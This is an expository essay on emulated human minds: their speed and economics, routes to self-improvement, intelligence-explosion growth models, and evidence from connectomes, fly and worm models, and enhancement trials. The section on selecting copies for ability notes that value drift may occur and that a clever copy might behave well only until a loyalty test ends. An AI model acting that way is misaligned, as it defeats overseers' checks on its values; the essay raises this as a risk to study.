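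A city whose inhabitants run at 1,000 times human speed can therefore be only about 15 kilometres across if everyone is to be able to meet. If they doubled their speed, the city would have to fit on a quarter of the land. Each of them would also need twice the computing power, so the heat from each square metre would rise eightfold. Spreading the hardware out would make it easier to cool but would lengthen signal delays. Hanson expects the result to be a few very dense, hot cities, whose districts may run at different speeds.

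Such a city can't keep doubling either. If it couldn't spread, it would be a thousand times as dense after ten doublings. Further growth would have to come from new cities, with delays in communication between them, or from emulations that accepted slower speeds.

Distance also matters inside the hardware. At a speed-up of a million, what takes a thousandth of a second in a brain has to take a billionth of a second. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the parts of the emulated brain would have to be about that close together. Switching speed has much more room to increase than signal speed. Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter can't switch more than about 10^15 times a second without breaking its chemical bonds, which is roughly 100,000 times as fast as today's computers.

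### Waiting for everything else

Speeding up minds does not speed up the things they work on. For a mind sped up 1,000 times, a 15-kilometre drive at 60 kilometres an hour would take more than ten subjective days, an overnight bacterial culture would take over a year, and a three-day trip to the Moon would take eight subjective years. Hanson expects such delays to encourage very local production and greatly discourage space travel.

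Smaller machines can respond faster, because the response time of many mechanical devices is proportional to their size, but a small excavator can't move a large rock. A fast emulation's sensors also collect less light in each subjective moment. Sandberg observes that the world would look dim and noisy to the emulation unless it had brighter light or more sensitive detectors.

At a speed-up of 1,000, a research project that needs ten months of thinking and two months of experiments would still take about a sixth as long as before. The thinking would take about seven hours, but the experiments would still take two months. Emulations could use the wait to plan better experiments or work on something else. If they had nothing useful to do, they could pause or slow down to save the cost of running at full speed.

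Hanson considers it a myth that faster minds would greatly raise economic growth. Their running costs rise in proportion to their speed. Speed is valuable when a result is needed early, but it doesn't shorten the time a factory takes to produce its own weight in machines.

### Growth that feels slow

To convert a doubling time into subjective time, multiply it by the speed-up.

| Speed-up | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 15 years |
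|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 year | 15 years |
| 16 | 16 months | 16 years | 240 years |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 1,000 years | 15,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 1 million years | 15 million years |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the usual speed in *The Age of Em*, would experience a monthly doubling of the economy as growth of about 0.8% per subjective year. By Hanson's figures, today's economy grows almost 5% a year. For the emulation to experience growth that fast, the economy would have to double every five and a half days.

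Faster emulations would experience slower economic growth, which would make their working lives more stable. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career takes 18 days, in which an economy that doubles monthly grows by about half. At 16 times human speed, the same career would take just over three years, in which the economy would double 37 times if it could keep growing at that rate. Hanson expects emulations slower than 1,000 times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end.

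Differences in speed would also affect who saves. If an investment doubled every month, someone living at human speed would have a strong reason to wait, but an emulation running 1,000 times faster would experience that month as about 83 years. Hanson argued in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast emulations, so they would be less inclined to invest. Since very fast growth requires owners to reinvest a large share of output, much of the saving might have to come from humans and slow emulations.

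## How emulations might improve their own minds

The limits on factories, energy and distance apply to emulations that think no better than their originals. If emulations could make themselves more capable, they might find cheaper ways to build power stations than human engineers would, and further ways to improve themselves.

Emulations could try to improve their own minds in six ways, which differ most in how much understanding of the brain they require. An engineer can move an emulation to a faster computer without knowing anything about brains, but reorganising its memory would require a theory of memory that nobody has yet.

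| Route | What changes | What engineers must understand | How they could detect a gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper hardware | The computer | Nothing about the brain | The same work takes less time or money | More or faster minds |
| More efficient code | How the software models cells and connections | Which details affect behaviour | The same behaviour takes less computing | More or faster minds |
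| Choosing and training copies | Which copies run and what they learn | Nothing about the brain | Better results at work | More skilled workers |
| Tweaks | Settings such as the strength of one type of synapse | How to alter a part | Trials on many copies | Perhaps a slightly smarter mind |
| Structural redesign | How the mind is organised | How the parts produce thought | Long trials on unfamiliar tasks | Possibly a much smarter mind |
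| Merging or splitting | Where one mind ends and another begins | How a brain stores memories and skills | The new minds keep the old abilities | Possibly a mind with wider knowledge, or a cheaper one |

### Better computers and better workers

When the price of computing halves, an employer can run two emulated engineers for the price of one, or run one at twice the speed. The faster engineer doesn't think any better than before, but she can do more thinking before a deadline. Computer chess gives some idea of how much that helps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that each time a given chess program gets several times as much computing power, it looks about the same number of moves further ahead and its rating rises by about the same amount. An emulated engineer with a thousand times as long to think would probably solve some problems that the person she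 was copied from could not, though she would still be unable to solve others.

More efficient code has the same effect as cheaper hardware. An early emulation might track the chemistry inside every cell because nobody knows which details matter. Engineers could leave out one detail at a time, start the old and new versions from the same saved state, and check whether the new one still works as well.

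These savings could be very large at first, but they would run out, for the same reason that slow tasks hold back a whole economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If synapses took up 90% of an emulation's computing, eliminating that computing would let the same hardware run ten times as many minds, but further work on synapses would achieve nothing.

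Employers could also get better work from emulations without altering them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving a worker's state regularly, finding her most productive moment, and using copies from that moment for every short task. People's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so he thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the job required, and employers would then copy her.

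Using only a worker's best state is a one-time gain. If she produces half as much on average as at her best, this doubles her output, and after that there is no better state to use.

Training offers more room for improvement, because copies allow unusually fair comparisons. If 1,000 copies of one lawyer take one course and 1,000 take another, the students are identical at the start, so any consistent difference in results must come from the courses. At a speed-up of 1,000, a ten-year course would take less than four days. But the graduates could still learn only what a human brain can learn.

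### Why gains might be modest

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for only a limited set of tweaks to emulated minds, because nobody yet understands how the emulated brains are organised. He expects a burst of exploration early on, after which the list of possible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to old financial software. If we had dozens of such programs that did similar jobs, but only their machine code and not their source code, it would be very hard to work out from them how to write a general financial system. Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the list, replied that emulations would not be much like today's software and that such analogies are tricky.

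Emulation would make brains easier to work on. Yudkowsky describes biological brains as "undocumented spaghetti code" that takes great feats of medical ingenuity to read, let alone edit. Researchers could read and edit every connection in an emulation, though the code would still be undocumented.

Without that understanding, most changes would do harm. A working brain depends on a vast number of parts whose settings suit one another, and there are many more ways to disrupt it than to improve it. If a change affects ten abilities and has an even chance of helping or harming each, the chance that it harms none is about one in a thousand.

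Much also depends on whether useful tweaks can be combined. If 1,000 tweaks each raised productivity by 0.1% and all worked together, productivity would rise 2.7-fold. At 1% each, it would rise about 21,000-fold, which is hard to believe. More likely, many tweaks would interfere with one another or suit different jobs, so each emulation could use only a few. Ten tweaks worth 1% each would add about 10% to productivity.

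Hanson is also sceptical about structural redesign. In a passage from the book, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he likens brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". If he is right, no single discovery about how minds are organised would make them much smarter. One reader complained that the studies Hanson cites for such assertions support them much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

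But Hanson also says in the same passage that humans are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors. Emulations would spend their time on exactly such tasks, including law, accounting and programming, so there may be much room for improvement. Human brains also had to run on scarce food and fit through the birth canal. Neither limit applies to an emulation, so some changes that evolution selected against might now help. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against redesigning the mind than against making small changes to it.

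Merging minds would probably be as hard as redesigning them. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. That would help colleagues understand each other, but they would remain separate people with separate memories.

Combining memories looks easiest for two copies of the same person. If two copies of a lawyer spend a day on different cases, their wiring is still almost identical in the evening, and software could list every synapse that has changed in either. Unrelated emulations would not have matching synapses to compare. Even with copies, if each synapse helps to store many memories, applying both sets of changes to one brain might garble the memories of both days.

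Copying a whole emulated mind is trivial, but copying only the parts needed for a particular job could save hardware. An accountant in a virtual office, for example, may have little use for the parts of her brain that control walking. However, Hanson cites evidence that many parts of the brain contribute to every task, so removing them might also make her worse at accounting.

### Trial and error on copies

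Shulman proposes improving emulations through experiments, which could work even if nobody understood why a change helped. Researchers would give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, test them all, and use the best performers as the starting point for the next generation. They could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The researchers would end the failed copies and reuse their hardware.

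With enough copies, researchers could detect gains too small to notice in any one worker. Suppose an emulated programmer's output typically varies by 20% from day to day, and a tweak raises her average by 1%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial with a good chance of detecting the gain would need about 6,300 copies with the tweak and 6,300 without, each working for one day. If the copies ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain, an eight-hour workday would take about 29 seconds.

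The trial would use about 50 years of one programmer's labour. If 5,000 programmers then adopted the tweak, their extra output would make up for that labour in a year. The trial would need much less labour if all the copies did the same task from the same saved state. If their output then varied by only 5%, about 400 copies in each group would be enough.

Cheap trials also produce false positives. About 25 of 1,000 useless tweaks would pass a test of this kind by luck, so researchers would have to retest every apparent success. They would also have to check how tweaks work together, and 1,000 tweaks make almost 500,000 pairs.

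Shulman expects some improvements to work only for the emulation on which researchers tested them, and others to work for unrelated emulations too. Improvements that worked for everyone would be far more valuable to the economy, because one series of trials could benefit every clan.

This seems the most promising route to a smarter mind, because it relies on an abundance of copies rather than a theory of the brain. It also raises an obvious moral problem. No hospital would permit a researcher to damage a thousand copies of a person to find one improvement, and if emulations are conscious, ending the damaged copies doesn't undo the harm.

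### Selecting for ability may change values

An evolutionary algorithm could automate these experiments. It would make random changes to many copies, test them all, keep the few that scored best and start the next round from those. Nobody would have to guess which changes might help, and small gains could build up over many rounds. If the tests measured general intelligence, later copies might become smarter than any human.

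The main objection is that selecting for ability may also change what the emulations value. The algorithm keeps any change that scores well, and nobody knows in any detail which features of a brain make a person kind, honest or loyal. For example, if a change stops a researcher's mind from wandering to her children, her score may improve partly because she no longer cares about them.

Values would drift even if they had nothing to do with ability. Suppose the random changes in each round typically shift a copy's concern for other people by one unit, up or down. After 100 rounds, the winner's concern will typically have moved 10 units, because the typical distance covered by random steps grows with the square root of the number of steps.

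Even a slight link between ability and concern for others would make the drift much faster and give it a direction. Suppose each round tests 1,000 copies, and changes that raise ability tend to reduce concern, with a correlation of −0.2. The ablest copy is typically 3.2 units above average in ability, so its concern is about 0.65 units below average. After 100 rounds, the total loss is about 65 units.

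Researchers could leave more time between rounds of improvement, so that each generation could study how to protect its values before producing the next. They could also stop after modest gains and ask the smarter copies to find a safer method. Shulman suggests checking copies' loyalties with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. But a test can detect only the changes its designers thought to look for, and a clever copy that suspected it was being tested might behave well until the test was over.

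Careful testing also takes time. At a speed-up of 1,000, a round that followed the copies for 20 subjective years would take about a week, and 100 rounds would take two years. Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only about that long. If each round lasted one subjective week, 100 rounds would take 17 hours but would miss any change of character that took years to appear.

Most random changes do harm, so the algorithm would produce many broken copies. Anyone willing to run it on copies of herself would have to be untroubled by that, and such a person may also be less careful about her values.

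### Whether one improvement leads to the next

Yudkowsky starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine smarter than any human could design a still smarter machine, which could do the same again. Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, says the key issue is whether smarter minds can design successors with an equal further gain in intelligence. He calls the claim that they can the proportionality thesis. If emulations 10% smarter than their originals can produce successors 10% smarter again, and so on, ability doubles in just over seven generations. But if each percentage gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

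Chalmers also asks whether the method that produces a mind is "extendible", meaning that a better version of the method would produce a more intelligent mind. Emulation by itself is not obviously extendible, because a better scan only gives a closer copy of the same person, and even a perfect copy would have only that person's abilities. Any further gain has to come from something else, such as tweaks, selection or an eventual theory of how the brain works.

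A simple equation shows how much depends on the size of the returns. Let *I* be the ability of emulated researchers, and suppose it rises at the rate:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*r*

Here *c* sets the initial pace and *r* gives the returns to improvement. If *r* is 1, researchers who are twice as able add to their ability twice as fast. If *r* is 0.5, they add to it only 1.4 times as fast, because further improvements are harder to find. If *r* is 1.5, they do so 2.8 times as fast.

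The table starts with an ability of 1 that is rising by 10% a year, so *c* is 0.1.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after *t* years | (1 + *ct*/2)² | *e*^(*ct*) | 1/(1 − *ct*/2)² |
| Time for the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Time for the second | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the third | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
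| Ability after 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Ability after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Ability after 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When *r* is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, as in Roodman's model of world output, which uses the same equation with *r* equal to his *B* plus 1. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the formula divides by zero at time 2/*c*, or 20 years here, though real minds would reach some physical limit before then.

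Early evidence would do little to show which case applied, because the three paths differ by only about 14% after five years, and a small error in measuring ability could hide that difference. There is also no reason for *r* to stay constant. It might be above 1 while researchers were finding the easy tweaks and fall well below 1 once they had used them up.

The result also depends on how one measures ability. The equation needs a scale on which a doubling has a clear meaning, such as the amount of useful research done in a subjective hour. IQ is not such a scale, since an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

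### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky calls the problem one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its abilities to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, each of which can help it find further improvements. He asks how large the gain is from each round.

He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, with neutrons that escaped without splitting an atom included in the average, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

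Delays between rounds of research would limit how quickly emulations could improve themselves, too. The next round can begin within minutes if an improvement only requires someone to change a setting and restart a copy. But if it requires a new kind of chip, the next round has to wait until a factory can produce it, and growth would be slow even if returns were large.

Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes, including an "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain takes far more work than the last. If improvement rises only with the base-10 logarithm of work, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 3 raises the total to just 3.001. In another outcome, an "intelligence combustion", smarter minds speed up growth gradually along with the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but says Hanson hasn't confirmed it.

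In an "intelligence explosion", a mind improves its own algorithms so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. One argument for this outcome is that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence may not become drastically harder to produce. Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He uses the three outcomes to illustrate an open problem, and asks others to state their assumptions precisely enough to be tested against history, so that some can be refuted.

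He also points out that Hanson's model of machine intelligence leaves the question out, because it doesn't include any mind smarter than a human.

### The strength of each loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the question into links that researchers can try to measure. In AI research, better algorithms make systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The strength of each link is its elasticity, here the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's overall strength.

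For example, suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds new algorithms 0.8% faster. The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, because they can provide tools for new discoveries or use up the easy ones. If 1% better algorithms directly speed up the search by 0.3%, the total is 0.7.

This total corresponds to *r* in the earlier equation. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. At exactly 1 the growth rate is constant, and above 1 it rises even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed.

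Automating research is not enough to make it accelerate. Emulated scientists could do all the work their originals did, and progress could still slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder.

For present AI research, Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from three numbers:

- **Return to research effort:** about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled.
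- **Effect of better algorithms on capability:** an elasticity of about 6.5, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, counts as a fixed percentage gain in capability.
- **Effect of capability on research effort:** unknown, but it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to accelerate by itself.

In other words, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true return may be further below the 15% threshold. But they find that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining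 acceleration in the near future. They have "almost no evidence" for their weakest estimate, the effect of capability on research.

This estimate doesn't apply directly to emulations. The figure of 6.5 is based on how AI models improve when developers train them with more computing, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. An emulation gets its abilities from a scan, so more efficient emulation code would make it cheaper to run but not smarter. Self-improvement in emulations depends instead on how much researchers' ability affects the rate at which they find tweaks, and how much those tweaks raise ability in turn, but nobody has measured either effect.

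The second link could easily be very weak. If a tenfold increase in the number of known tweaks raised ability by only 10%, its elasticity would be about 0.04. Researchers who were 1% more able would then have to find tweaks about 24% faster for the strength of the loop to reach 1.

Improvements to emulations might help with more kinds of work than improvements to other AI would. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at AI research while improving little at other economically valuable work. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so a tweak that made an emulated neuroscientist better at research might also help an emulated lawyer or engineer. But researchers who selected copies for their scores on one kind of test could still produce minds that were good at little else.

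Emulations could also keep improving through a loop in the economy. More capable minds produce more, and their owners can spend the extra income on computers that run more researchers and experiments. This could sustain improvement even if the loop between ability and tweaks were too weak to do so. If finding tweaks were as hard as raising productivity in general, Bloom's estimate of 0.32 would apply, and doubling the research effort every year would eventually raise ability by about 25% a year. That growth would continue only while factories could keep doubling the number of computers and useful tweaks remained to be found.

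## What experiments on brains and early emulations show

Shulman's trials on thousands of copies require a working emulation, which nobody has built. For now, the evidence on whether small changes can improve a mind comes from computer models of animal nervous systems, genetically altered mice and attempts to make healthy people think better.

### Wiring maps and working models

Much of the recent progress has been in making connectomes, maps of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish, according to the field survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues,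 2025).

To build a working emulation, researchers need a connectome, but they also have to know how strong each synapse is, how each type of neuron responds to signals, and how both change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. The table draws on their survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce | What is missing |
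|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All of it, in several individuals | Zigzag crawling guided by chemicals | Over half the neurons, learning, most chemical signalling |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Holding position in moving water | A finished map, most of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Activity of feeding and grooming circuits | Learning, background activity, most chemical signalling |
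| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Responses of the visual cortex to films | Nearly all the wiring, most behaviour |

Researchers published the first worm connectome in 1986. They have been trying to simulate the animal for over 25 years, with little success, as Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* recounts. In BAAIWorm, a model released in 2024, simulated neurons sense their surroundings and drive 96 muscles, whose movement changes what the neurons sense next. But the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out.

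Progress has been slow partly because a wiring map doesn't show where signals go. In 2023, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread in ways the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they aren't connected to. Neuropeptides are one class of these molecules, and the worm has more than 300 of them, about as many as it has neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounted for neuropeptides.

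Models can also learn to predict a worm's neural activity from recordings. One such approach works for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Extending this to two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms instead of the 284 available. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's movements from its neural activity. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the model assumes that each neuron's activity depends on what the worm is doing and not on the other neurons. This may be enough to predict crawling, but the model doesn't reproduce the circuit that causes it.

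### What the fly models can do

The most encouraging result comes from a simulation of more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons, which Philip Shiu and colleagues built from a connectome in 2024. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a constant, which was the same for the whole brain. They chose the constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

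Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits matched experiments, a little below the 95% reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Some predictions were about the effects of silencing particular neurons, which researchers then tested in living flies. These results support the porting argument well, at least for simple responses, because most of the model's predictions were right even though it had almost no information beyond the wiring. But its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

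Shiu, also a co-author of the survey, works at Eon Systems, a startup that says it has connected the model to a simulated body. Eon's video shows a virtual fly walking, grooming and drinking. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had published code for the brain model but not for the new part, its connection to the body.

A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings. Its release led to many online videos in which virtual flies played computer games or traded cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program on top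 of the connectome did the learning, which made the connectome "beside the point".

Research groups are working on the same problem more carefully. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated body with the fly's wiring built into its controller. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from untrained wiring, which would be better evidence that the wiring itself produces the movement.

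### Mice, humans and the problem of learning

Researchers have recorded about 75,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. A model trained on recordings from mice watching films predicts how neurons will respond to new films. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse brain at once, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Engineers would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. In humans, the largest map at this level of detail covers about a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

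Supercomputers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, not far from the 20,000 chips in the LessWrong memo's estimate. But these runs test only the computers, because there is no complete map of a human brain's wiring to load into them. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* says modelling the human brain is still "out of reach".

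The State of Brain Emulation Report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says that lack of data is a bigger obstacle than hardware. It is also unclear which data an emulation needs. The philosophical paper *Everything and More* argues that a wiring map might not be enough to reproduce a person's intelligence and character, and that emulation becomes much harder if the brain's chemistry matters too.

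For an employer, the most serious gap would be learning. An emulated lawyer whose synapses never changed might answer a question well, but she couldn't remember a new client the next day. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a forum essay, points out that scientists have some grasp of processes inside a neuron that take less than a second, but know little about those that take more than about five seconds. The essay says these slower processes are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters.

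Researchers can already make changes to the worm and fly models that would be difficult in the animals. When they removed synapses or the fine branches of neurons from BAAIWorm, its neural activity lost coordination and it crawled forward less well. A model of the fly's visual system depended heavily on having the right connections and on each being correctly labeled as excitatory or inhibitory. These experiments show that a change can easily break a model, but they don't test whether any change could make an animal smarter.

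### A smarter mouse

An experiment on living mice provides more direct evidence. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues genetically altered mice to make more of one component of the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps synapses strengthen during learning. With this small change, the mice learned faster and remembered better than ordinary mice on several tests.

It may also have had a drawback. Another group later found that mice with extra amounts of the same component were more sensitive to lasting pain. Researchers might catch such a side effect in an emulation if they thought to test for it, but a test of job performance could easily miss it.

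### Drugs, stimulation and training in people

The essay on intelligence amplification calls drugs and brain training "weaksauce" and says magnetic stimulation probably is too. It cites no trials, but the evidence from healthy adults mostly supports this view. Researchers usually measure such effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

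Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by about 0.4 on tests of recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect.

These drugs may help less with work than with tests. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a bag's weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were less efficient. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

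Results for electrical stimulation depend on the method. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in which a weak, steady current passed through the scalp, and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) pooled about 100 studies of alternating current, which is meant to strengthen the brain's natural rhythms. They found modest to moderate gains, although the studies varied widely in their methods and participants.

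Working-memory training gives people practice at holding information in mind while using it. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) reviewed 87 publications and found that trainees got better at similar memory tasks. But they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with people who spent the time on another activity. An employer could therefore train an emulation for a particular task, but shouldn't expect the training to make her smarter in general.

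People with bigger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 across 88 studies, and Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults. With a correlation of 0.19, people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 10%) larger than average score roughly three IQ points higher on average. Even if brain size caused the whole difference, gaining 15 points would require a brain about 50% larger.

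Adding neurons to an emulation would not necessarily have the same effect either, because people with large brains grew up with them, while the new neurons would have to connect usefully to a mind that had already formed. The essay suggests that long-range communication may limit problem-solving more than the number of neurons does. It notes that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, fills about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's.

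### What an emulation would change

Tweaks to emulations might achieve more than the small effects seen in people. A pill reaches the whole brain and much of the body, and doctors have to keep the dose low enough to protect the heart and allow sleep. In an emulation, a researcher could strengthen one type of synapse in one region by 2%, test the result and then restore the original exactly.

Trials on people are also too small to find many weak effects. A trial that gave each person either modafinil or a placebo would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drug's gain of 0.12 standard deviations. It would need that many because people differ from one another and can't take the same test twice without remembering it. Copies of one emulation would start out identical, and each could take the test with no memory of it.

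Better experiments would help only if there are useful changes to find, and human genetics gives some reason to think there are. The essay reports that scores based on many genetic variants explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Most of these variants have tiny effects, which suggests that many small differences between brains can add up to a noticeable difference in ability.

But genes have much of their effect while a brain is growing. For gene editing in adult brains, the essay's optimistic guess is a limit of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, partly because some periods of learning have already passed. An emulation scanned from an adult has the same disadvantage. Changing the model of one protein would alter how the emulation's neurons behaved from then on, but it wouldn't produce the brain that would have grown with that protein from birth.

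An emulation that thinks well might not have the values of the person it was copied from. According to the essay, the deeper parts of the brain, which matter most for values, vary more in their biology than the cortex and would take much more work to model accurately. If developers filled gaps in the model with whatever made the emulation perform well, they would put its values at the same risk as if they selected copies for ability.

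### One general ability or several

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the scores have a common cause, a tweak to it could improve every kind of work, but if they depend on several separate systems, a tweak to one system would help only with some jobs.

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, Adam Hampshire and colleagues (2012) argued that human intelligence depends on several systems. They scanned the brains of 16 people doing 12 mental tasks and found that the tasks drew on two main networks, one for short-term memory and one for reasoning. Results from about 44,600 people who took the tests online pointed to a third, verbal ability. In their view, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others mostly because each test uses more than one of these systems.

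Critics doubted that the data could support this conclusion. Richard Haier and colleagues (2014) objected that 16 people were too few. Michael Ashton and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the relations between the test scores and found that a model with a general factor fitted better. A more basic limitation is that scans showing which brain areas most people use for a task don't explain why some people do it better than others.

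A statistical general factor doesn't prove that abilities share a single cause in the brain. Researchers could test this directly in emulations by altering one network in many copies and seeing which abilities changed. The answer would affect how far clans specialise, since tweaks that help with only one kind of work would lead clans to take up different trades.

### Why evolution did not make the change first

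In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) pose what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge to any suggested enhancement: if the change is so good, why haven't people already evolved that way? The challenge is a reason to distrust simple tweaks, because evolution has had plenty of time to try slightly more or less of each chemical in the brain. Unaltered mice, for example, make less of the receptor component as they mature. Evolution could probably have kept the level high, and there may be a reason it didn't.

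Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of reason that would favour an enhancement. The first is that the trade-offs have changed since people evolved, for example because the food supply and the kinds of work people do are different now.

Another possible answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people want. Applying this answer to emulations requires care, because an employer's aims may also differ from the worker's.

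The last is that evolution couldn't have made the change. Evolution works by small steps, each good enough to survive, so it can't easily reach a better design by way of worse ones. Engineers could change many parts of an emulation at once and use things that no animal can grow. The essay suggests linking distant brain areas with artificial connections faster than nerve fibres. In a living brain, this would take over a million connections to have a major effect, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes tend to kill neurons. An emulation would need no surgery, but somebody would still have to work out which areas to connect.

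Changes that pass this test are a better place for researchers to start than random changes, though they may still not work. The test also suggests that the largest gains may come from changes that a living brain couldn't support.

### How long a mind can keep learning

A worker who could learn for 1,000 subjective years would be much more useful than one who became set in her ways after 50. In people, different abilities peak at very different ages. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine (2015) analysed tests from nearly 50,000 people and found that mental speed peaked around the end of the teens, while vocabulary kept growing into middle age or later. Zanichelli and colleagues note that mice also learn more slowly and explore less as they age.

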